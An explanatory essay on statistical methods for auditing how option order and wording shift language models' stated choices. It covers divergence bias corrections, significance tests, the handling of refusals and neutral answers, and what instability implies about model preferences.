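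The formula is the first term of a series. *Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Stewart, 2019) gives the next term of the entropy shortfall, which contains 1/p for every option, where p is the option's probability, and so grows large when an option is rare. For five draws from a model that picks X with probability 0.99, the first term is 0.10 and the second 0.33 in natural logarithms, but the shortfall cannot exceed the entropy, which is 0.056. The series is useless in this case, and subtracting 0.12 bits from the model's divergence would overcorrect by almost 0.1 bits. A reasonable rule is to trust the correction only if each option would appear at least a few times under each presentation.

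Long lists of options easily break this rule. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied the first-order correction to samples that were small relative to the number of possible outcomes. The corrected information estimates averaged −1.153 bits and fell as low as −3.169, although information can't be negative. At the extreme, three more sophisticated corrections also gave wrong estimates, which stayed near the same ceiling as the uncorrected one. Because these estimates were plausible, the errors were harder to notice than a negative result.

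The number of options to enter in the formula, K, may be unclear. In the airport study by Huang and colleagues, a single response from Llama 3.3 70B gave 19 destinations a probability above zero, and 20 responses together covered 32. For the 8B model, the count rose from 29 to 100. The prompt listed 300 airports, so an analyst could defend several values of K, each giving a different correction.

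Other methods need fewer assumptions. Stewart uses the *jackknife*, which estimates the bias from how the divergence changes when each draw is left out in turn. The remaining error shrinks with the square of the sample size. *Bias Analysis in Entropy Estimation* proposes entropy estimates that are less biased than the simple correction when probabilities are small. None of these methods can recover an option that never appeared in the sample, so collecting more draws or grouping rare options is often better than using a more sophisticated formula.

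### Which agreement rates are biased

The average agreement between single draws has no such bias. Two independent draws match with probability Σ P(a) Q(a), so the share of matches is correct on average, even with one draw per presentation. More draws make it more precise.

The excess disagreement is agreement within presentations minus agreement between them. Its estimate can be unbiased too, provided the analyst doesn't compare any draw with itself when calculating agreement within a presentation. Suppose the leaning model picks X in 19 of 20 draws when X is first and in 14 of 20 when X is second, exactly in line with its probabilities. Pairs of different draws match 90.0 percent of the time in the first order and 55.8 percent in the second, for an average of 72.9 percent. Pairs from different orders match 68 percent of the time, so the estimated excess is 4.9 points. Squaring the difference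 in frequencies gives 6.25 points, which is the true value in this case. Over many samples, however, the squared difference averages about 7.5 points, while the estimate from pairs averages 6.25.

Small samples can make agreement between majority choices look too low or too high, depending on the model. The leaning model's true majority choices always agree, but with five draws per order the sampled majorities match only 84 percent of the time, because X sometimes loses the vote when it is second. With 21 draws per order, they match 97 percent of the time. For the near-tied model, whose true majority choices never agree, small samples give far too much agreement. Majority agreement can therefore be compared across studies only if they use the same number of draws and the same temperature.

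### Testing one item

The bias formula is closely related to a standard significance test, the G test. This test compares each observed count O with the count E that would be expected if all presentations shared the pooled distribution:

G = 2 Σ O ln(O/E), over all presentations and options

With m draws per presentation, O is m times the sampled probability and E is m times the pooled one. The sum then becomes N times the Jensen–Shannon divergence in natural logarithms, so

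G = 2N ln 2 × JS, with JS in bits

If the true distributions are equal, G approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (presentations − 1)(options − 1) degrees of freedom. Its mean equals its degrees of freedom, so dividing the degrees of freedom by 2N ln 2 gives the bias formula. The test already allows for the bias, so it should use the uncorrected divergence. Bâ warns that the uncorrected estimate causes false positives, but then shows that a test using the corrected estimate, with its threshold shifted to match, makes exactly the same decisions.

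The leaning model chose X 19 times out of 20 in the first order and 14 times out of 20 in the second, so G is 4.7 and p is about 0.03. *Fisher's exact test* gives a p of about 0.09. It takes the total of seven Y choices as fixed and calculates the probability that chance would split them at least this unevenly between the two orders. The probability that at most one falls in the first order is 4.6 percent, and the opposite split is equally likely. With seven Y choices, the G test would therefore indicate an effect 9 percent of the time when order had none, instead of the intended 5 percent. Fisher's test is safer here, although it can miss real effects in small samples.

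The chi-square approximation is more accurate when the variables are evenly split. In Bâ's simulation of two evenly split binary variables, the statistic had a mean of 1.05 and a variance of 2.10 in samples of 50, close to the theoretical values of 1 and 2.

A small effect can require hundreds of draws. If the near-tied model's samples matched its probabilities perfectly, G would reach the 5 percent threshold of 3.84 at about 380 draws in total. In real samples G varies around that value, so a test with 380 draws would detect the effect only about half the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time takes about 780 draws. The number of draws needed is roughly inversely proportional to the divergence, so samples that perfectly matched the leaning model's probabilities would reach the threshold with only 33. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026) analyse this relation between divergence and the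 amount of data needed in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*.

Testing many items separately produces false alarms, about 50 for every 1,000 unaffected items at the 5 percent level. Picking out the largest effect causes a similar problem. Someone who tries 30 rewordings of a prompt and reports the most damaging one needs a stricter test than someone who tries only one. The same problem arises in DNA analysis. Grosse, Bernaola-Galvan and colleagues (2002), in *Analysis of symbolic sequences using the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, approximated how the divergence varies in random sequences. *Simplifying the mosaic description of DNA sequences* uses the chi-square relation to decide where to cut a sequence into segments of different composition. Because this method keeps the cut with the largest divergence, it also needs a stricter test than a single comparison would.

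### Testing many items together

With one draw per order on many items, *McNemar's test* can show whether the flips favour one direction. Call the option that comes first in the first presentation X. Let b be the number of items on which the model switches from X to Y when the order is reversed, and c the number on which it switches from Y to X. The statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

with one degree of freedom. Items on which the choice stays the same don't enter the formula. For 100 items with the leaning model's probabilities, the expected counts are 28.5 and 3.5, which give 19.5, far above the threshold. For the near-tied model, the expected counts reach the threshold at about 194 items, or 388 draws. That is almost the same number of draws as a test of one item needs, but the draws now support a conclusion about a whole set of items.

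McNemar's test can't detect effects that cancel. If five items flip toward the first position and five toward the second, the statistic is 0. The test also has little power when few items flip. In the temporal-preference study by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 flipped on four of 48 pairs when the prompt stated no time horizon. All four flips went the same way, but four fair coin tosses would all match with probability 0.125, so this is weak evidence of a direction.

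A *permutation test* works for almost any measure. If presentation has no effect on an item, it doesn't matter which draws came from which presentation. The analyst shuffles the presentation labels among the draws of each item, recomputes the average divergence over all items, and repeats this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a divergence at least as high as the observed one. The average divergence over the shuffles estimates how much chance alone would produce, which is useful for measures that have no bias formula, such as total variation distance.

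The draws must be shuffled only within their own item, since different items can have very different distributions. The test also requires repeated draws for each order. With one draw per order, swapping the two answers doesn't change whether they differ, so every shuffle gives the same flip rate. If a model's answers never vary when the same prompt is repeated at temperature 0, there is no sampling noise to test, and a single flip establishes a presentation effect on that item. How often the effect would occur on other items remains uncertain.

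*Bootstrapping by item* estimates this uncertainty. The analyst randomly draws a new set of items from the original set, allowing repeats, and recomputes the average. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the averages forms an interval. Each time an item is drawn, all its presentations and sampled answers must be included, because ten answers about one item provide less information about other items than ten answers about ten items.

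Suppose a model follows position on 50 items and content on another 50, and an experimenter collects ten pairs of answers per item. The flip rate is 0.50. Treating all 1,000 pairs as independent gives an interval of about 0.47 to 0.53, but resampling the 100 items gives 0.40 to 0.60. The problem is worse for the Qwen result, where the 48 pairs came from only three items, each a different sum of money.

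Huang and colleagues also resampled the units they wanted to generalise about, such as the travellers' personas, and rounded their results to match the width of the intervals. To show how their estimates settled with more responses, they instead drew subsets of their 20 responses without replacement. A subset of 20 is always the full set, so the interval there has zero width. Huang and colleagues note that this is a property of the method and not evidence of convergence.

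Bootstrapping the items gives a confidence interval but doesn't correct bias in the estimates for individual items, so that bias should be corrected first. The interval also doesn't account for variation across wordings that weren't tested. A study with three templates supports claims about only those three, and resampling them would be too crude to support broader claims.

### Refusals, ties and unreadable answers

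A model may refuse, declare a tie or write something the scoring script can't match to an option. These answers are usually more common on some items than others. In the MoralChoice survey's ambiguous scenarios, GPT-3.5-turbo, text-bison-001 and three small models refused more often than the other models, even though the prompt forbade answers beginning with "I cannot". The small models mostly just refused, while the two larger ones usually referred to the scenario in their refusals. Dropping refusals like these can remove the cases a model treats as most contentious.

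The choice of method can change a score more than the presentation does. Suppose a model answers an item ten times with each ordering of options X and Y. With X first, it picks X nine times and Y once. With X second, it picks X three times, picks Y once and refuses six times.

| Treatment of refusals | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the refused answers | 0.15 | 0.029 |
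| Count each as half X and half Y | 0.30 | 0.091 |
| Count refusal as a third option | 0.60 | 0.413 |
| Drop the whole item | none | none |

Dropping the refused answers leaves shares of 0.90 and 0.75 to compare, with the second estimated from four draws. Splitting the refusals equally between X and Y pulls the second share toward one half, as if the model had become indifferent. Counting refusal as an option gives a much higher divergence, 0.413 bits, because the refusal rate rose from 0 to 60 percent. The change in refusals accounts for 0.396 of those bits, and the change in choices between X and Y accounts for 0.017. Reporting the two parts separately is more informative than reporting any of the single scores.

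If the model in the example had refused all ten times with X second, filling in 0.5 would mean comparing 0.90 with 0.50, for a divergence of 0.147 bits. Scherrer and colleagues filled in 0.5 in such cases. Counting refusal as an option would instead give a divergence of 1 bit, the maximum. Agreement rates are just as sensitive to how refusals are handled. A model that refuses every prompt has perfect agreement if refusal counts as an option, 50 percent agreement if a coin toss replaces each refusal, and no score if the item is dropped.

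It makes sense to count a refusal as an outcome, because it is the model's own response and a user would notice if it appeared in only one order. An unreadable answer may only reflect a fault in the script that reads the answers. The analyst should fix the script where possible, drop the answers that are still unreadable, and report the share dropped under each presentation. Huang and colleagues, for example, converted misformatted airport names to standard codes and discarded those they couldn't identify. A tie is a legitimate answer if the prompt allows it. Giving each option half a point is reasonable for estimating which option the model favours, but ties should remain a separate category for measuring stability, so that a switch from "X" to "tie" counts as a change.

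Offering "no preference" as an answer creates a new item because it changes the set of options. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, then had them choose between actions in dilemmas involving the same 16 values. In one version the models had to pick a side, and in another they could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When these neutral answers were allowed, their share on the direct questions about values ranged from 48.2 to 100 percent.

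The team excluded neutral answers when it ranked the values. Letting models answer neutrally only in the direct questions raised the correlation between the two rankings for most models, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas too brought many correlations close to zero or below, because some models gave few definite answers from which to rank the values.

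Mahajan and colleagues conclude that neutral answers filter out weak preferences. This is plausible, but offering a neutral option may also have changed the definite answers. Ranking the original forced choices again, using only the pairs on which a model later expressed a preference, would separate the two effects. The results do show that studies that drop neutral answers should report how many. Dropping an entire model for its neutrality, as *Alignment Revisited* did with Claude, leaves out even more information.

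### An audit from start to finish

An audit of presentation effects can use six presentations, three wordings each shown in both orders, which is enough to separate an order effect from a wording effect. Labels should vary independently of position. People who haven't seen the results should check that the wordings are versions of the same question, and the set should stay fixed once the test begins. It also helps to score each wording separately. When Scherrer and colleagues did this, several models, including Cohere's command-medium and OpenAI's text-davinci-001, were sensitive to order under all three wordings.

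If the answer is a single token and the vendor reveals the probabilities, one call per presentation gives the choice distribution without sampling noise. The auditor should check that the option labels account for nearly all of the probability, and compare a few dozen written answers with the probabilities. If the model reasons before it answers, sampling is necessary. In that case, each call needs a fresh context, and calls for different presentations should be mixed together. Scherrer and colleagues recorded the time of every call because a model accessed through an API can change during a survey. If one option order were tested on Monday and the other on Friday, a model update in between could look like an order effect.

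The number of repeats needed depends on the effect being measured. One draw per order on many items efficiently detects a bias toward the first position. Small shifts that differ in direction from item to item require more draws per item. Suppose every item shifts by ten points, like the near-tied model, but in varying directions, so that the excess disagreement is 1 point. With 8,000 calls, two draws per order on 2,000 items give a standard error of about 1 point, which is too large to detect the effect. Twenty draws per order on 200 items give a standard error of about 0.34 points, which is small enough to detect it. A pilot with 20 items can show how random the answers are before the auditor commits the budget.

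The results should include the average divergence and the average entropy, with their units and any correction applied. They should also include the single-draw flip rate, the disagreement between repeats, the share of first-position choices and the rate of missing answers under each presentation. Each average needs a confidence interval computed by resampling the items. Publishing the raw counts for every item and presentation lets readers calculate measures the auditor left out.

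The number of calls is the number of items times presentations times draws:

| Design | Calls per model |
|---|---|
| 100 items, six presentations, token probabilities | 600 |
| One near-tied item, 80 percent chance of detection | 780 |
| 100 items, six presentations, ten draws each | 6,000 |
| MoralChoice survey | 61,410 |

When a model writes a long chain of reasoning before each answer, the length of its answers can affect the cost more than the number of calls does. An auditor with a small budget should cut the number of wordings first, and keep both orders of the options and at least two draws of each.

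## What an instability score says about a model's preferences

A high instability score seems to show that a model has no real preference between the options. Written out in full, the argument is:

- A model prefers X to Y only if it chooses X under every equivalent presentation.
- The presentations in the test are equivalent.
- The model chooses X under some of them and Y under others.
- Therefore, the model does not prefer X to Y.

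The argument is valid, but its conclusion covers only one pair of options. A model with no preference between two similar films may still strongly prefer either film to a tax form. Two single sampled answers can also differ even when presentation has no effect, so a difference between them doesn't show that presentation changed the choice.

### Indifference

A model that prefers neither option may be indifferent between them. In standard choice theory, as Chawla and colleagues describe it, preferences are complete if, for every pair, the chooser either prefers one option or is indifferent. An indifferent chooser can pick X when the options are presented in one order and Y when they are presented in the other without being inconsistent, so a model can flip on some pairs and still have complete, orderly preferences.

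Alternatively, the model may not rank the two options at all. Philosophers distinguish this from indifference by slightly improving one option. If someone is exactly indifferent between a job in Leeds and a job in Bristol, an extra £10 a year for one of them should make them prefer that job. If they still can't decide, they weren't exactly indifferent.

GPT-4o's choice between money and a car, from *Utility Engineering*, allows a crude version of this test. The model took the car at $1,000 and the money at $10,000 in either order, but at $3,000 it took whichever was listed first. If larger sums only ever make the money more attractive, GPT-4o switches to the money somewhere between $1,000 and $3,000 when the money is listed first, and somewhere between $3,000 and $10,000 when it is listed second. The gap between these switching points measures the position bias in dollars. It is at most $9,000,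 and testing more sums would narrow it down. A model that chose only by position would have no switching point.

The reversal at $3,000 is weak evidence that GPT-4o lacks preferences about money and cars, because its choices depend on the order of the options only within a limited range of sums. Outside that range, its choices depend on what the options are.

### Stable preferences with noisy choices

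Requiring a model to choose X under *every* equivalent presentation is too strict if a preference is a tendency. In random-utility models, such as Bradley–Terry, the chooser prefers the option with the higher score but sometimes picks the other one because of noise.

Position bias can be included as a bonus for whichever option comes first. If u is the strength of the preference for X and b is the bonus, both measured in log odds, then

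log odds of X when X is first = u + b

log odds of X when X is second = u − b

The probabilities of the four imaginary models give these values, in natural logarithms:

| Model | Preference for X (u) | Position bonus (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 |
| Near-tied | 0 | 0.20 |
| Leaning | 1.90 | 1.05 |
| Position follower | undetermined | infinite |

On this account, the leaning model prefers X, and the near-tied model has no preference between X and Y. Yet the leaning model has the higher total variation distance, 0.25 compared with 0.10. A divergence measures how much the presentation affects a model's choices, and a model can have both a large presentation effect and a larger preference. Its usual choice reverses only if b is greater than the size of u.

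Any two probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 yield some u and some b, so no result for a single item can refute this defence. It can fail only when the same scores have to predict choices across many pairs. When Chawla and colleagues ran such a test, nearly every model failed on every task, so they proposed that a model's choices mix several rankings. They use "preferences" to mean only that the choices look as though rankings had produced them, and make no claim about the mechanism.

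Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise another objection in *Position*, which is about the people whose ratings companies use to train language models. If a person chooses answer A over answer B in 75 percent of contexts, that is a weak preference for A under a random-utility model. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often right, but the same 75 percent could come from someone who has no view and answers to be cooperative, or from someone who responds to the wording or the order.

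Sampling a language model repeatedly on each version of a question can distinguish randomness in its choices from the effect of wording or order. But if the model splits evenly between the options in every version, repeated sampling cannot show whether it is indifferent between them or has no view about them.

### Wording that carries information

A change of choice is evidence against a preference only if the two prompts ask the same thing, and in some published comparisons they clearly don't. One general question in *Alignment Revisited* asks whether people prioritise physical attractiveness over financial success when choosing partners. The matching scenario tells the model that it is Peter, who earns $80,000 a year, and asks which of two women he likes. Because the general question asks for a belief about other people, a model could answer "yes" and then, as Peter, choose the woman with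 the higher income without being inconsistent.

Extra information can also change an answer legitimately. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi discusses how Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 estimated a 41 percent chance that it is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally. Its estimate fell to between 15 and 35 percent after it received extensive internal documents and the draft of its own system card (the report a developer publishes about a model). thezvi objects that this selection of documents was slanted. That may be a good reason to distrust the lower estimate, but the drop isn't a presentation effect, because the second prompt contained new evidence.

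Even the order of a list can be informative, because people often put the most important item first. A model that has learned from human writing might reasonably treat the first position as a recommendation. If so, the bias should disappear once the model learns that the order is random. But when Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo that the options had been shuffled, its bias rose slightly. Some models also lean toward the last option, which this explanation doesn't predict. Anyone who defends a model's changing choices as a response to hidden information should say what that information is and which option it should favor.

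### Cultural values in five models

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the best-developed case for treating apparent preferences as products of the test. It examines the claim that language models hold the values of particular cultures. The paper tests GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large at temperature 0 and averages three runs of each query.

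In one experiment, Khan and colleagues used 180 survey questions with four-point answer scales and responses from 15 countries. They reversed the direction of the scale, so that 1 could mean "very important" or "not at all important", and varied whether the model replied with a number or with the text of the answer. The resulting shifts often exceeded the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

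This is strong evidence against claims about culture, because a test can't establish which country a model resembles if reversing the scale moves the model's answers further than the typical distance between countries. It is weaker evidence that the model has no views, because the benchmark compares national averages, which differ much less than individuals do. A closer human comparison would measure how far reversing the scale moves individual people's answers.

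Another experiment tested whether models reveal preferences without being asked about values. For each of six cultural dimensions, GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to make 100 pairs in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist. The five models then rated the letters under various conditions. The table shows the range of effects across the six dimensions.

| Change in the test | Smallest effect | Largest effect | Dimensions with p below 0.01 |
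|---|---|---|---|
| Rating letters jointly or separately | 0.025 | 0.168 | 3 |
| Four, five or six points on the scale | 0.031 | 0.088 | 4 |
| Role of manager, applicant or coach | 0.064 | 0.367 | 3 |
| Giving reasons before the rating | 0.015 | 0.770 | 3 |

The effects for the scale and the role are standard deviations, while the others are differences between two conditions, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. All four changes also alter more than presentation. Adding a point to the scale changes the available answers, and a careers coach may look for different things in a letter than a hiring manager does. Khan and colleagues chose the roles because they expected them not to affect views on quality, which is debatable. Asking for reasons had the largest effect, but reasoning first may let a model use information it would otherwise miss. The survey experiment left the available answers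 unchanged, so it is better evidence about invariance.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few cultural dimensions predict the rest. With only a few dimensions, groupings of countries were close to random for both the models' answers and the human data. This is a good reason not to generalise from a narrow survey, but it can't show that models lack values, since the human data gave the same result.

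Another test prompted the models to answer as people from particular countries would. With one published prompt, their answers differed from human answers on average 6.14 times as much as different countries' answers differed from each other. An optimised prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. These results measure how well models imitate other people, not what the models themselves prefer.

Khan and colleagues are more cautious in their conclusion than in their title. They write that stable preferences may exist in specific circumstances, and that their work doesn't show that tests of cultural alignment are fundamentally invalid.

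### Allowing a neutral answer

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a result from *Utility Engineering*, in which GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries more than lives in others. They used the same 11 countries, compared every pair in both directions, and repeated each comparison three times at temperature 1. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale with a "no preference" option, it chose that option every time, so all 11 countries scored 0.50.

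They interpret the ranking of countries as a product of the forced choice. This is partly right, because nothing in the five-point results suggests that GPT-4o would produce such a ranking without being forced to choose. But a forced choice doesn't explain why some countries scored higher than others. Each pair appeared in both directions, so a model that was indifferent, or that chose by position, would give every country about the same average score. Uneven scores require some tendency, however weak, that depends on the countries.

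The neutral answers are ambiguous too, because GPT-4o may treat the lives as equal, or it may have learned in training that "no preference" is the acceptable reply to such questions. Either would produce neutral answers 100 percent of the time. The four-point result measures what GPT-4o does when it has to choose, while the five-point result measures whether it expresses a preference when it can avoid doing so.

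Allowing neutral answers also affects how well the ranking of values that a model states matches the ranking that its choices in dilemmas reveal. In *Mind the Gap*, by Mahajan and colleagues, the correlation between the two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2 when every question forced a choice, and about 0.7 when only the direct questions allowed neutral answers. With only 16 values, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to differ significantly from zero at the 5 percent level, so 0.2 is compatible with no relationship, while 0.7 is clear evidence of one. If the study had used only forced choices, it would have given the impression that Llama's stated values had little to do with its decisions.

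When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, several small Mistral models chose them in nearly every case. The low correlations in this condition therefore reflect the lack of data more than a conflict between stated and revealed values.

More capable models also had higher correlations when only the direct questions allowed neutral answers. But this result covers 16 models and is significant for rank correlation (0.58, p = 0.02) but not linear correlation (0.42, p = 0.11). It also needs replication because the relationship did not appear when both parts of the study forced a choice or when both allowed neutral answers.

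Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and repeated the dilemmas. If the ranking summarised priorities that already guided the model's choices, adding it should not have made those choices less consistent with it. A few small models became more consistent with their stated values, but many models became less consistent, including all the Claude models. The stated ranking may be a poor summary of a model's priorities, or a list of 16 ranked values may be hard to apply to a dilemma.

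### Preferences made while answering

People also violate invariance, but few would conclude that people have no preferences. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people asked to choose between two bets often pick one with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the riskier bet when asked to price the same bets. They found the same reversal in Las Vegas in 1973.

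A preregistered experiment in 2026 looked for this reversal in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of bets. Separate calls asked each model which bet it preferred and what price it would sell each one for, with ten samples of each answer. Let p be the share of choices that go to the safer bet, and q the probability that the safer bet gets the higher price, with ties split evenly. The inconsistency rate is

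p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

Suppose a model chooses the safer bet 80 percent of the time but prices it higher only 35 percent of the time. If one choice and one pricing are drawn independently, they favor different bets with probability 0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.59, which is the single-draw flip rate. The lowest flip rate these probabilities allow is their difference, 0.45, which is the total variation distance.

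| Reasoning setting | Inconsistency rate | Lowest possible rate | Safer bet chosen, riskier bet priced higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 48.4% | 34.2% | 38.9% |
| Highest | 30.7% | 27.1% | 25.4% |

More reasoning lowered the inconsistency rate by 17.7 points, but the lowest possible rate fell by only 7.1. The other 10.6 points of the drop came from answers varying less from sample to sample. Reasoning therefore made the models much more predictable but only somewhat more coherent. Most of the inconsistency was in the same direction as people's, which random answers wouldn't produce.

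Many pairs of bets in the experiment had nearly equal expected values, so a nearly indifferent model could produce a reversal by breaking ties differently in the two tasks. Visible answers were about ten times as long at the highest setting, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of length. Preference reversals are also widely discussed, so the models may have reproduced a pattern in their training data. But inconsistency was low when one bet was plainly better than the other, so the models could at least compare bets.

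Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one when asked, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Asking people to price a bet draws their attention to the prize, while asking them to choose between bets draws it to the chance of winning. On this view, the argument from instability is partly right, since people may have had no settled preference between the two bets beforehand. But they construct their preferences in regular ways, so researchers can still predict which question will lead to which answer.

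Ghafouri and colleagues found large inconsistencies in two sets of ratings that people gave for AI research. In one, a person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. When the same person rated a pair of nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points 19.9 percent of the time. In the other data set, people rated how harmful requests were. For pairs of requests that the team judged equivalent, 16.7 percent of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. That data set contains no repeats of the same wording, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from wording and how much from people's ordinary inconsistency.

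Their own survey of wording effects had only 15 participants, who rated two pairs of equivalent requests. The average rating moved by 17.7 points between wordings, but only two participants (about 13 percent) changed any rating by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile. The reported spread implies that one of the two pairs shifted by at least 25.7 points on average. Even if two people had moved by the maximum of 99 points and the other 13 by 14 points each, the average would be only 25.3. The survey is too small, and its figures too doubtful, to serve as a human baseline for language models.

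Moore and colleagues found large models about as consistent as people, using a larger sample but a comparison that favoured the models. The human evidence does show that violations of invariance are common among people. Anyone who takes such violations as proof that a model has no preferences must either conclude the same about people in many of their choices or explain why the standard should differ.

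### Why stability is not enough

A perfectly stable score doesn't prove that a model has a preference either. Suppose a model always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet. Reordering the options, relabelling them as 1 and 2 or rewording the question wouldn't change its choices, so it would have a divergence of 0 and an agreement rate of 1. If the options are tasks, renaming them would reveal the rule. If the options are themselves names, this test isn't possible, because changing the spelling changes the option itself.

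In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, four of five models chose baby names that start with a vowel over names that don't in 74 to 76 percent of comparisons, averaged over 50 wordings and both orders of the names. When three random rankings of the names decided the same comparisons instead, names starting with a vowel won only 40 to 48 percent, so the particular pairs don't explain the result. The result might come from a taste for the sound of vowels or be a by-product of which names are fashionable, and a stability score would be the same in either case.

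Refusals can be just as stable. A model trained to answer "I have no preferences" to every question about itself would give that answer however the options were ordered or worded. To find out whether a stable answer depends on the options, an experimenter has to change the options themselves. If a model calls two tasks equally good, and still does after one of them is made dangerous or pointless, its answer doesn't depend on what the tasks are.

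Consistency within one conversation is also weak evidence of a preference. *Alignment Revisited* recommends a fresh session for every prompt because models tend to keep later answers consistent with earlier ones. A model that chose the bridge task at random could keep choosing it because its first answer is still in the text it reads.

People can be consistent for uninteresting reasons too. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of their raters judged requests to be 13.2 points more harmful on average, and that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. The limits of the scale could explain part of this, since someone who rates every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Keeping only the consistent raters would then favor people who give high harm ratings. They also point out that a person who always takes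 "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent while answering a different question from the one intended.

Ghafouri and colleagues look for several signs that a person's preference is genuine: it lasts over time, survives rewording, predicts what the person does, and fits with related attitudes. For a language model, the equivalent would be that its choices between tasks predict how it behaves when it can stop or switch tasks, and that they extend sensibly to new tasks.

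Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports task preferences as part of an assessment of the model's welfare. According to *Task Preferences*, an outside summary of the card, the company had its models choose between two tasks at a time from a set of 3,600 synthetic tasks. The best predictors of the choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult the tasks were judged to be. Mythos Preview's choices had the highest correlation with difficulty of any model tested, and it was the first model with a significant preference for tasks that involve more autonomy.

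Such correlations show which kinds of task a model tends to choose, but not how many of its individual choices would flip if the order of the options in each pair were reversed. A correlation with harmlessness also cannot distinguish a preference from a trained habit of avoiding harmful requests, since either would produce it.

According to *Section 5* of the outside summary, the same welfare assessment also used probes that track "functional emotions" inside the model, including while it chose between tasks. If a probe reading for a task predicted whether the model would choose it, that would be a kind of evidence that choices alone can't provide. But the readings may also depend on the prompt, so an experimenter would have to take them with the options in both orders too.
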